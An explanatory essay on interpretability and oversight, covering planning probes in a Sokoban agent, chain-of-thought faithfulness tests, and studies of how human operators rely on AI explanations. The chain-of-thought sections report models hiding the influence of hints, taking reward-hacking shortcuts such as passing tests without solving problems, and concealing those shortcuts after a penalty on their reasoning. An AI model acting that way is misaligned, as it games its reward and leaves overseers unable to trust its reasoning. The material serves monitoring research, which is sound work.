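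A network can contain information that it never uses, so accurate predictions alone don't show that the arrows guide the agent. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the plan and watched what happened. They built levels with a short and a long route, on which the agent normally took the short one. Then they added the weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, compared with changes of similar size in random directions:

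| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Same, random change | Route of a box | Same, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These were simple levels made for the purpose, but *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on standard hard levels. The researchers' probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the plan for a box redirected it as intended in 49.3% of cases. The success rate was 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box. Changing the plan for the agent's own route worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the second measure. On hard levels, the plan for the boxes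 therefore seems to have much more influence than the plan for the agent's route. In most cases the agent also returned to a better plan once the researchers stopped interfering.

Taufeeque and colleagues also explained why the agent often walks in circles at the start of a level. Its plan changes 60% faster while it circles than at other times, and forcing it to stand still for six steps at the start raises its success rate by 4.7%. The agent apparently circles to gain computing time before a push it can't undo. A saliency map or a forecast of the next reward would be unlikely to reveal this, because the benefit comes from computation inside the network while the moves themselves achieve nothing useful on the board.

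A follow-up by the same group, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the plan is visible even without probes. The three layers contain 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square. By inspecting them all, the researchers found 59 that record future movement. For example, one channel has high values on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. The connections between these channels build the plan in several steps:

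1. Some connections place short pieces of a route next to boxes and targets.
2. Others extend each piece by a square at a time, straight ahead if possible and around a corner if not.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a route and then spread back along it until the last few steps disappear.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker one.

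This partly settles a disagreement. Bush and colleagues had compared the process to a search that evaluates possible routes, while the 2024 study found no sign that the network compares the values of several plans. The follow-up shows that alternative routes do compete, at least piece by piece. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

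To test the labels, the team erased what the 59 movement channels had stored from earlier steps, which cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen movement channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The team also made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, which let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level even though it had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares.

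Much of the network is still unexplained. The researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and they describe the work as a partial reconstruction. They can only guess that the network estimates its total future reward by counting the squares on its planned routes. But they found similar channels and connections in four other networks trained in the same way.

The results also show how easily people could misjudge an agent's goal from its behaviour. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because its network extends all routes at the same speed and the shorter one connects first. Its movement channels do not record length. However, because the agent loses 0.1 points per step, an observer would conclude that it weighs the length of each route. The researchers exploited this timing to make the agent take the longer route. "It prefers short routes" therefore predicts the agent's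 behaviour well on ordinary levels, but it gives the wrong reason and fails when something delays the shorter route.

An operator could use the arrows to predict a box's path many moves in advance, which none of the explanations in the Ms. Pacman study allowed. The three Sokoban studies did not test whether seeing the arrows helps people. The method also benefited from a network whose activations line up with the squares of the board and from researchers who guessed correctly what a plan would look like. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but say it is still unknown whether agents in general learn to plan.

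## Explanations that language models write about their own decisions

Researchers had to search the Sokoban agent's network for its plans, but many language models write something that looks like a plan in ordinary English as they work through a problem before answering. This text, called a chain of thought, is a form of self-explanation, meaning that the system that makes a decision also writes the account of it. It requires no surrogate or probe, and an operator can read it without training, but it can still be wrong about how the model reached its answer.

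### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and programming because a computer can check the results. In a common method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its model R1, one training step works as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, each with reasoning and an answer.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For programs, it runs tests.
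3. The training program makes the text of attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the text of the others less likely.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training uses these differences to adjust the reasoning as well as the answer, so reasoning that leads to correct answers becomes more common. But the reward is the same whether or not the reasoning truthfully describes how the model reached its answer.

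In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates the company's first convincing results with reasoning models to mid-2023. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists multi-step reasoning and theorem proving among the data for reinforcement learning. When models are trained on computer tasks, their actions also include clicks and keystrokes, and the reward can depend on whether a form is filled in correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 72.6% on computer tasks that took the model roughly 40 minutes each, and credits reinforcement learning among other work. An operator who returns after 40 minutes and finds something odd will naturally look for the reason in the model's written reasoning.

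### Reasoning, summaries and later accounts

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence that answer, because the network receives all the text so far as input for the next word. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the mechanisms the model used. For an operator, this means that the answer should depend on the steps and that the steps should include everything that strongly influenced the answer. No readable text can list every calculation in a large network, so researchers test for particular influences.

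Reasoning written before the answer can still fail the first requirement. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, adopt a distinction between computation, where the model needs the written steps to find the answer, and rationalisation, where the answer is already fixed and the text only justifies it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can keep writing long after their answer is fixed.

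*Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) describes the full reasoning of leading models as hidden, so operators may have to depend on summaries or final answers. A summary should include whatever mattered in the original reasoning, but it can't supply what that reasoning left out.

An explanation that a model writes after its decision can't have influenced that decision. If someone asks why a model rejected a loan application, the reply may cite a low income because that is a common reason for rejecting loans. That explanation is faithful only if the low income caused the rejection. Researchers can check this by raising the income in the application and running the model again, just as they would test an explanation from outside the model.

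### The hint test

The hint test looks for influences that the written reasoning leaves out. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, carried it out in these steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the question again, now with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor.
3. If the answer changes to the one in the hint, the hint counts as an influence.
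4. For these cases only, a classifier checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Suppose a hint in the prompt changes 40 of a model's 100 answers, and the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40 cases. The faithfulness rate is then 25%. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found this rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), as Young reports. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length isn't a reliable sign of completeness.

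Young ran the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice its earlier rate, possibly because the new hints were more explicit. Model size explained very little of the variation. Two models with 32 billion weights scored 56.3% and 81.0%, and one that uses only about 5 billion weights at a time scored 84.9%. Larger learned models may be harder to understand, but apparently not because their written reasoning omits more.

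The results depended heavily on the type of hint and on how the classifier worked. The main classifier was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The alternative first searched for telltale words and sent only unclear cases to three other models:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and three models |
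|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A word search counts reasoning as faithful if it mentions the professor. But the reasoning may then present a derivation that looks independent, without showing how much the professor's opinion affected the answer. A percentage for "faithfulness" therefore means little without the definition used. The test can also count a chance change of answer as an effect of the hint. Dhoot and colleagues correct for this by subtracting how often the model picks the same wrong answer without a hint.

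Operators who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select exactly one answer, so models that gave only an answer may just have been following instructions.

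### Easy and hard tasks

Several experiments suggest that written reasoning is more faithful on harder problems, the opposite of what we would expect if harder tasks lead to decisions that people can't follow. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) reports that reasoning was less faithful on easier versions of addition tasks, and often less faithful in larger models than in smaller ones. Replacing the reasoning with rows of full stops removed the gain in accuracy, so the gain did not come merely from extra computing time.

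*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists that replacement among four tests of whether an answer depends on the reasoning. The others are asking for an answer without reasoning, rephrasing the reasoning, and inserting a mistake. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used mistakes. They took correct solutions from a small model, Gemma-2-9B, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue:

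| Task set | Normal accuracy | Planted mistake led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On school mathematics, the model usually reached the right answer as if the altered step were not there. An operator who read that step would have learned little about how the model reached its answer. The table also compares different kinds of mistake, because only the school mathematics set had altered numbers and operations. But the pattern held in a fairer comparison, where mistakes in words led to wrong answers in 6.5% of cases on school mathematics and altered numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on harder arithmetic.

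A model may also follow a planted mistake because it is too weak to recognise it, which would make it seem to rely more on the steps it writes itself than it really does. Difficulty had less effect on a model trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning, which resisted planted mistakes better. Even an answer that depends on every written step may also depend on something the model did not write down.

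Dhoot and colleagues varied the difficulty of the hints in the hint test. They gave eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, science questions that each model answered correctly in at least half of its attempts. A simple hint stated a wrong answer outright, and a complex hint gave a calculation that led to one. All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain. They followed these hints without mentioning them 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose the same answers without a hint, and the difference was largest for GPT-5.5.

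With complex hints, the excess was close to zero for most models, but it was 5 points for GPT-5.5 and 17 for Qwen3.5-122B, which received a different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always mentioned them. This is probably because a model has to write down a calculation it can't do in one pass through the network. The experiment can't exclude another explanation, that models are less likely to follow a bad hint once they have worked through it in writing.

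Difficulty in this sense depends on the model as well as the task. Dhoot and colleagues measured it as the accuracy a model gains by reasoning in writing instead of answering immediately. For multiplying large numbers, the gain was 44 to 56 percentage points for GPT-5.5 but at most 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. As models improve, they can do more of the same task without writing anything down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports this with the finding that models that were better at predicting text before further training also reasoned better without written steps.

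Models may keep mentioning a hint even when they could follow it silently. In the study by Dhoot and colleagues, models followed hints without mentioning them in at most 30% of cases, even where written reasoning added little accuracy. The researchers suspect that training has made mentioning hints a habit, and warn that other training could remove it.

### A penalty on the reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally extended to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't solve the problem. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*,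 words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% rise means it took 126 at the end. The number it mentioned would then have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone counting suspicious words in the reasoning would have seen a great improvement, although the model was taking more shortcuts and disclosing fewer of them.

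In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger models. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues' training increased a model's use of hints to gain reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding informative reasoning instead. Their measure is the mutual information between the reasoning T and the output Y,

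I(T; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | T),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning and H(Y | T) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If two outputs seem equally likely at first and the reasoning settles which one will follow, it provides one bit. The method improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and it helped some models without that problem too.

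The measure is incomplete because a text can predict an output without giving the reason for it. A justification the model writes after settling on an answer may predict that answer perfectly. But prediction alone is useful to an operator who mainly wants a warning before a harmful action.

### What an operator can learn by reading

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that reading a model's reasoning is worthwhile even though, like all known forms of oversight, it misses some misbehaviour. They recommend using it alongside other methods. This seems right given the alternatives. People who saw saliency maps in the Ms. Pacman study identified an agent's goal no more often than chance, whereas a model's reasoning can include a plain statement that the model is about to take a shortcut. The comparison is indirect, because the game agents produced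 no written reasoning.

Operators who read a model's reasoning benefit mostly from what it includes. Suppose an improper hint influences 20 of 100 answers, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint only when it had an influence. If the reasoning acknowledges 25% of these cases (the faithfulness rate), the operator can identify 5 of them with certainty. The hint still influenced 15 of the other 95 answers, so when the reasoning doesn't mention it, the chance that it influenced the answer falls only from 20% to about 16%. At a faithfulness rate of 90%, that chance falls to about 2%. An operator who doesn't know the rate for the model and task at hand can act on an admission but shouldn't be reassured when there isn't one.

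Methods that read the network's activations may do better than reading its text in some cases. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin that probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted its use of hints as well as a language model that read all of the reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning did better still. This counts against the idea that the text is the best available evidence. But a probe requires access to the network and has to be trained for a particular question, while someone reading the text may notice a problem that nobody thought to look for.

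Recent evidence on leading models weakens the case for relying on the text. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' poor control over their own reasoning as reassuring. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has much stronger control. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control, and it expected reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. Both this control and the ability to reason without written steps are imperfect measures of what an operator would miss. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, also found in pre-release tests that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

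*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers say GPT-6 Astra reasons less in visible text. *Capable yet Parsimonious* compares four leading models on mathematics problems and finds that they differ much more in the total amount they write than in the length of each step. Short sentences alone don't explain why Astra's reasoning is compact. The model may need fewer steps, or it may carry out more of them without writing them down, and an operator can't tell which from the text alone.

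## What operators need from explanations, and what they do with them

An operator who has read a model's reasoning or looked at a saliency map still has to decide whether to let the system continue. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, names three such decisions: when to trust an agent, when to take control, and when to give it further advice. The third premise of the argument is that explanations restore enough understanding for operators to use complex models well. This is true only if explanations improve these decisions, and an operator can enjoy an explanation, and even understand it, without deciding any better.

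### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means using the system where it does well and overriding it where it does badly. Operators rely on it too much when they follow wrong advice and too little when they reject good advice. The standard for doing well depends on how accurate the operator would be alone. In fog, a system that is right 70% of the time is worth following for an operator who would be right 50% of the time alone, but not for one who would be right 90% of the time.

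Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and an operator who overrides one always turns a right decision into a wrong one or the reverse. Explanations could then have this effect:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 76 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| All recommendations followed | 90 | 97 |
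| Right decisions in the end | 82 | 81 |

A developer who counted only how often operators follow the system would report a success, although they now miss 18 of its 20 mistakes.

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so people may rely on a system they distrust because they have no time to do the work themselves. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) sorts 97 user studies by whether they measured trust, understanding, usability or the joint performance of people and AI. Of these, only joint performance comes close to measuring appropriate reliance. Satisfaction is an especially weak substitute because, as Shymanski, Brue and Sen argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), most explanations make users more satisfied regardless of their quality or correctness. A satisfaction survey that compares a new kind of explanation with no explanation will therefore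 tend to favour the explanation.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) sets a more demanding standard, under which a successful explanation should let users predict what the system will do, explain its errors, and judge when and how to rely on it. Few researchers test whether explanations do this. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI, only 126 (0.7%) had validated their methods with people.

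### The DARPA program

DARPA's explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, was an exception. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that it aimed to create systems that end users can understand and appropriately trust. Eleven teams developed explainable models and interfaces, and another team studied the psychology of explanation.

About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, according to Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Researchers guided 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the others worked on their own. Turek, who managed the program in its last years, lists these main findings:

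- People preferred systems that explained their decisions.
- Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help.
- Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse.
- Letting users give the system advice raised their trust well beyond what explanations alone achieved.

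Turek gives no effect sizes for these findings and cites an evaluation report from May 2019, so they may not cover the later studies.

Choosing a task difficult enough for explanations to help is harder than it sounds. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a study in which people without expertise in biology sorted images of four kinds of breast cancer cells. The researchers had expected the task to be hard enough, but it was not. They suggest instead asking people to predict the outputs of models of different quality, which would separate people's skill at the task from their knowledge of the model.

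Turek also reports a study with radiologists that shows why that separation matters. The system looked for collapsed lungs in medical images and explained each answer with examples from its training. The radiologists were better at predicting the algorithm's answers than at identifying the condition. They evidently had a fairly good mental model of the algorithm, but a doctor who can predict a wrong answer without recognising that it is wrong will not correct it.

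### The CAMEL study

One of the program's projects, CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning), tested reliance directly by letting participants choose when to use an AI agent. Charles River Analytics led the project under a contract worth almost $8 million. Participants played a small custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II together with the agent, which was trained by deep reinforcement learning.

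The first design had little success. Two groups of five marines defended a base against three enemies with different amounts of health, and the participant could control both groups or hand one to the agent. Each surviving marine earned 20 points and the base's supply depot up to 100, for a maximum of 300 per wave. Druce and colleagues found that an agent would need both broad strategy and fine control of its units to do well. Its behaviour would then depend on too many details to explain in about an hour to participants with no background in AI. They concluded that designers must consider the complexity of the agent and its environment together with the user's time and background.

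For the final study, the team wanted a task hard enough that people would need help, and an agent that was sometimes harmful to use, so they planted faults that made the agent fail in about a third of the waves. When a fault was triggered, the agent stopped attacking and just walked towards the enemy. One fault occurred when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the number of marines was odd. A participant who noticed only the enemy's position would have seen the agent sometimes succeed and sometimes fail there for no apparent reason.

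The researchers measured performance and mental models at three stages:

1. Participants did the whole task themselves.
2. They played with the agent but without explanations.
3. They played with the agent after studying explanations of its recorded games.

The explanations were counterfactuals, for example that the agent would have moved elsewhere if more than two enemies had been in the top half of the map. According to XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, they came from a separate model fitted to several hundred of the agent's games. This model matched the agent's actions with over 99% accuracy on unseen data. The interface also showed the agent's estimate of how well it would do.

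After the explanations, participants had more accurate mental models, chose better when to use the agent, and scored higher. Druce and colleagues found no evidence of a significant improvement without explanations. Some participants also used the agent in situations where it would normally have failed, by positioning their own units to lure enemies out of the bottom left quarter and so avoid triggering the fault. This is an alternative to simply following or overriding the agent, and it requires knowing what causes a failure as well as how likely it is.

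This result is the best support for the third premise from the studies of game-playing agents, but its strength is hard to judge. Druce and colleagues don't state the number of participants or the size of the improvements. Charles River Analytics' *CAMEL* reports that the study supported all major hypotheses, but it gives no figures either. Participants received the explanations last, so practice may account for part of the gain. The faults also suited the method unusually well, because each was a definite rule about positions, health or numbers of units, the kinds of quantity the explanations mention. The Amidar agent's failures followed no such rule, so a counterfactual could not have supplied one.

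In an earlier CAMEL study, 22 people classified images of pedestrians. Explanations increased their trust in the system and their acceptance of it, but did not make them more accurate at predicting what it would do.

### Beliefs that survived the explanations

The StarCraft players had 50 to 100 hours of experience with the game, which had given them firm ideas about how a computer player behaves. Commercial game AI rarely fails badly, so after a few failures several participants called the agent terrible and hardly wanted to use it. This was under-reliance, because the agent did well in about two thirds of the waves.

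Other participants understood an explanation but rejected it, even though it was correct and consistent. They could not think of a reason for the agent to fail in that way, because no human would.

Many participants also described the agent as if it were a person, saying that it was "scared of the big enemies" or that it got overwhelmed. One gave an elaborate account in which the agent went for the biggest enemy and had to be rescued, although simple behaviour such as attacking the nearest enemy was enough to produce what people saw. Such accounts can predict behaviour for a while. But an operator who believes that an agent is scared of large enemies will keep it away from them but still send it into the bottom left quarter with seven marines.

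The team changed these beliefs, but it took a lot of work. An experimenter introduced each part of the interface, and participants read explanations aloud and reflected on their meaning several times before exploring on their own. Sharply contrasting examples of good and bad play, described in the game's terms, also helped. An operator who receives the same explanations in a pop-up window may learn much less.

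### During the task and afterwards

Druce and colleagues ruled out explanations during play because the agent was too complex to explain in real time. Reading an explanation during a task also takes attention away from the task. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested explanations in teams of people and agents and found that the extra information helped novices, although the effort of processing it could hold them back. Experts performed worse with it, probably because they already knew enough that the explanation distracted them more than it helped.

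EASA treats explanations given during operation separately from those given afterwards, which reflects this difference. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) describes the later kind as serving governance and maintenance. Operators can also use the time after a task for training. The US Army developed the after-action review for this purpose in the 1970s. In it, a team compares what should have happened with what did happen and works out why.

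Dodge, Anderson and colleagues adapted the procedure to AI in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, after noticing that people had to invent their own way of studying an agent. At each decision under review, participants first say what they think should happen. They then watch the agent act, describe what it did, explain why, and write down what they have learned. Giving their own view first is meant to stop them from simply going along with whatever the agent does.

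In one test, experienced strategy-game players with no AI background looked for ten known flaws in the agent's reasoning. Everyone received the same explanations, but only some followed the procedure. Those who did submitted 13.2 problem reports on average, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found significantly more of the flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. Since the explanations were the same, the difference came from how people used them.

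A review after the task comes too late to improve the decision an operator has just made, and its lessons may go out of date when developers update the agent or the operator meets a new kind of situation. Druce, quoted in Charles River Analytics' *From Tools to Trusted Teammates*, therefore describes CAMEL's explanations as part of training with an AI rather than a "one-off" exposure. This approach seems sensible for operators who work under time pressure, because they learn the agent's weaknesses in advance and need only a short reminder during the task.

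### Air traffic controllers and other professionals

Professional operators have more at stake than game players and know their task better. Air traffic controllers are the most studied professionals in this area. Part of their work is to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically by telling pilots to change heading or altitude.

Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules and decides only the next instruction. Falcon optimises plans for all the aircraft involved and displays them as lines on the screen. For both agents, the display marked the "relevant" aircraft, meaning those that limited what the selected aircraft could safely do.

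This simple marking let controllers diagnose mistakes. In one case Hawk treated a slower aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers objected that the difference in speed was only 12 knots. At that rate the faster aircraft gains one nautical mile every five minutes, so the risk was remote and the agent was too cautious. The explanation helped because the controllers knew what a correct one would have looked like.

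Controllers generally found Hawk easier to interpret, but they could not understand why it kept steering one aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation. They valued Falcon's complete plans but found them a lot to take in. Transparency and safety were not always enough to earn trust, which depended mostly on whether the agents worked to professional standards and fell when an agent repeated a mistake. These are preliminary observations from an ongoing project and include no performance measurements.

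In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden. The controllers first solved 36 conflicts themselves. Weeks later, they received advice that matched their own style, the average style of the group, or neither. The advice appeared as a line showing the new heading, either alone, with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or with the diagram and a written explanation.

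Controllers' responses depended on how well the advice matched their preferences, especially on how much distance it left between aircraft. The amount of explanation had no overall effect. One reason may be that each controller saw the same two traffic situations nine times, which left little to explain by the end. The written explanation also stated the system's target distance, which a controller who prefers a wider margin can understand and still disagree with.

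Controllers sometimes reject advice that exactly matches their own solutions. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015) reports an earlier experiment in which controllers saw disguised replays of their own past solutions, presented as a computer's advice, and rejected them in 25% of cases. Controllers may be inconsistent from day to day, or they may judge a solution more harshly when they believe it comes from a machine. Under either explanation, the 25% rejection rate is weak evidence about the quality of the advice.

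Few of these studies involved a policy trained by reinforcement learning:

| Study | Professionals | Source of the decisions or advice |
|---|---|---|
| Procter and colleagues | Air traffic controllers | Rules (Hawk) and optimisation (Falcon) |
| Westin and colleagues, personal style | Air traffic controllers | Researchers' reconstruction of each controller's habits |
| Westin and colleagues, group style | Air traffic controllers | Network trained to imitate controllers |
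| Westin and colleagues, neither | Air traffic controllers | Q-learning agent that tunes a standard avoidance method |
| Replays of past solutions | Air traffic controllers | The controllers themselves |
| Study reported by Turek | Radiologists | Trained image classifier |
| Mehmeti and colleagues | None | DQN agent |

Mehmeti and colleagues trained a deep network by reinforcement learning, but only to fly one aircraft around a circular no-fly zone on an empty map. They explain the network by measuring how sensitive its highest action value is to each input, and they interpret its high sensitivity to the zone's coordinates as awareness of the danger. But the zone appears to have stayed in the middle of the map throughout training. If so, the network never learned what a change in those coordinates means, and its sensitivity to them could be an accident. Professional controllers might have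 noticed this problem, but none took part in the study.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision tools in a power grid control room. It offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines, and they decide which plan to use, if any. Operators can compare the plans, but the paper does not test whether this helps them choose better.

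### When explanations make wrong advice convincing

In the experiment on apartment prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, people who could see a model's formula were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. Explanations can also persuade people to accept errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Working with the AI improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further.

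A likely reason is that such explanations present support for the AI's answer even when it is wrong, for example by highlighting words that favor it. A busy reader may take the mere presence of reasons as a sign that the AI is competent.

People may ignore explanations when checking them is not worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake. In difficult mazes, explanations that made the answer easy to check reduced over-reliance. This could also explain DARPA's finding that explanations are most helpful when the AI is wrong.

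Another way to reduce over-reliance is to change the procedure. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) made people think before accepting advice, for example by having them decide on their own before they saw the AI's answer. This reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. The after-action review by Dodge and colleagues also requires people to make a prediction first.

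None of these three experiments used an agent that acts over many steps, so the first reply may not fully apply to such agents. A route through a maze, like an assignment in a 3-SAT problem, is easier to check than to find, but an action whose benefit arrives 50 steps later is usually hard to check, even with an explanation. Knowing in advance where these agents fail is probably more useful to operators than trying to verify each decision.

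### Choosing a simpler agent

Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, more consistent and less capable agent may make a better team than a complex and more capable one. A small calculation shows when this would be true. Let p be the share of cases the agent handles well, d the share of its failures that the operator catches, and h the share of caught failures that the operator then handles well. If the operator never overrides a good decision, the team succeeds in a share of

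p + (1 − p) · d · h

of all cases. Suppose operators catch 10% of the failures of a capable but unpredictable agent and 90% of those of a simpler one:

| Agent | Succeeds alone | Team, skilled operator (h = 0.8) | Team, weak operator (h = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, unpredictable | 90% | 90.8% | 90.3% |
| Simpler, predictable | 80% | 94.4% | 85.4% |

The simpler agent is better only if the operator can take over competently. It also loses its advantage as the capable agent improves. If the capable agent succeeded alone in 98% of cases, it would beat even the simpler agent paired with a skilled operator. The proposal therefore suits tasks that people already do well, such as routine air traffic control, better than tasks they cannot do without the agent.

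The CAMEL study did not compare a simple agent with a complex one, so it doesn't test the proposal. Siu and colleagues (2021) provide more direct evidence. They had people play the cooperative card game Hanabi with a rule-based agent and with a trained one. People clearly preferred the simpler, rule-based agent, but the scores did not differ significantly. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) cites this study for the point that a high-performing agent is not automatically a good teammate.

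A more complex agent can be easier to explain if its complexity has a readable structure. Dodge and colleagues compared explanations of an agent that plans ahead through a tree of possible moves with explanations that had no such tree. The 11 people who saw the tree drew on the explanations in 48 statements about the agent's reasoning, while the 11 others did so in 20. The study was small and measured what people said, not how well they worked with the agent. Still, it suggests that predictability and simplicity are separate goals, and that an engineer who needs a predictable agent doesn't always have to give up capability.

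### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to come with instructions for operators. These must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, known risks, foreseeable circumstances that could reduce its accuracy, and the measures for human oversight. They must cover explanations of individual outputs only where the system can provide them.

Under Article 14, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, override the system and decide not to use it in a particular situation. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. Developers can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. Article 26 requires this organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

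Together, these duties are close to a legal description of appropriate reliance. A correct statement that an agent fails when an enemy is in the bottom left quarter and the number of marines is odd would help an overseer meet them more than a saliency map for every move would. But Article 14 sets no test of whether overseers can notice a failure. A developer could therefore cite an explanation screen that users like as evidence of oversight, although users' satisfaction is weak evidence that they rely on the agent appropriately.

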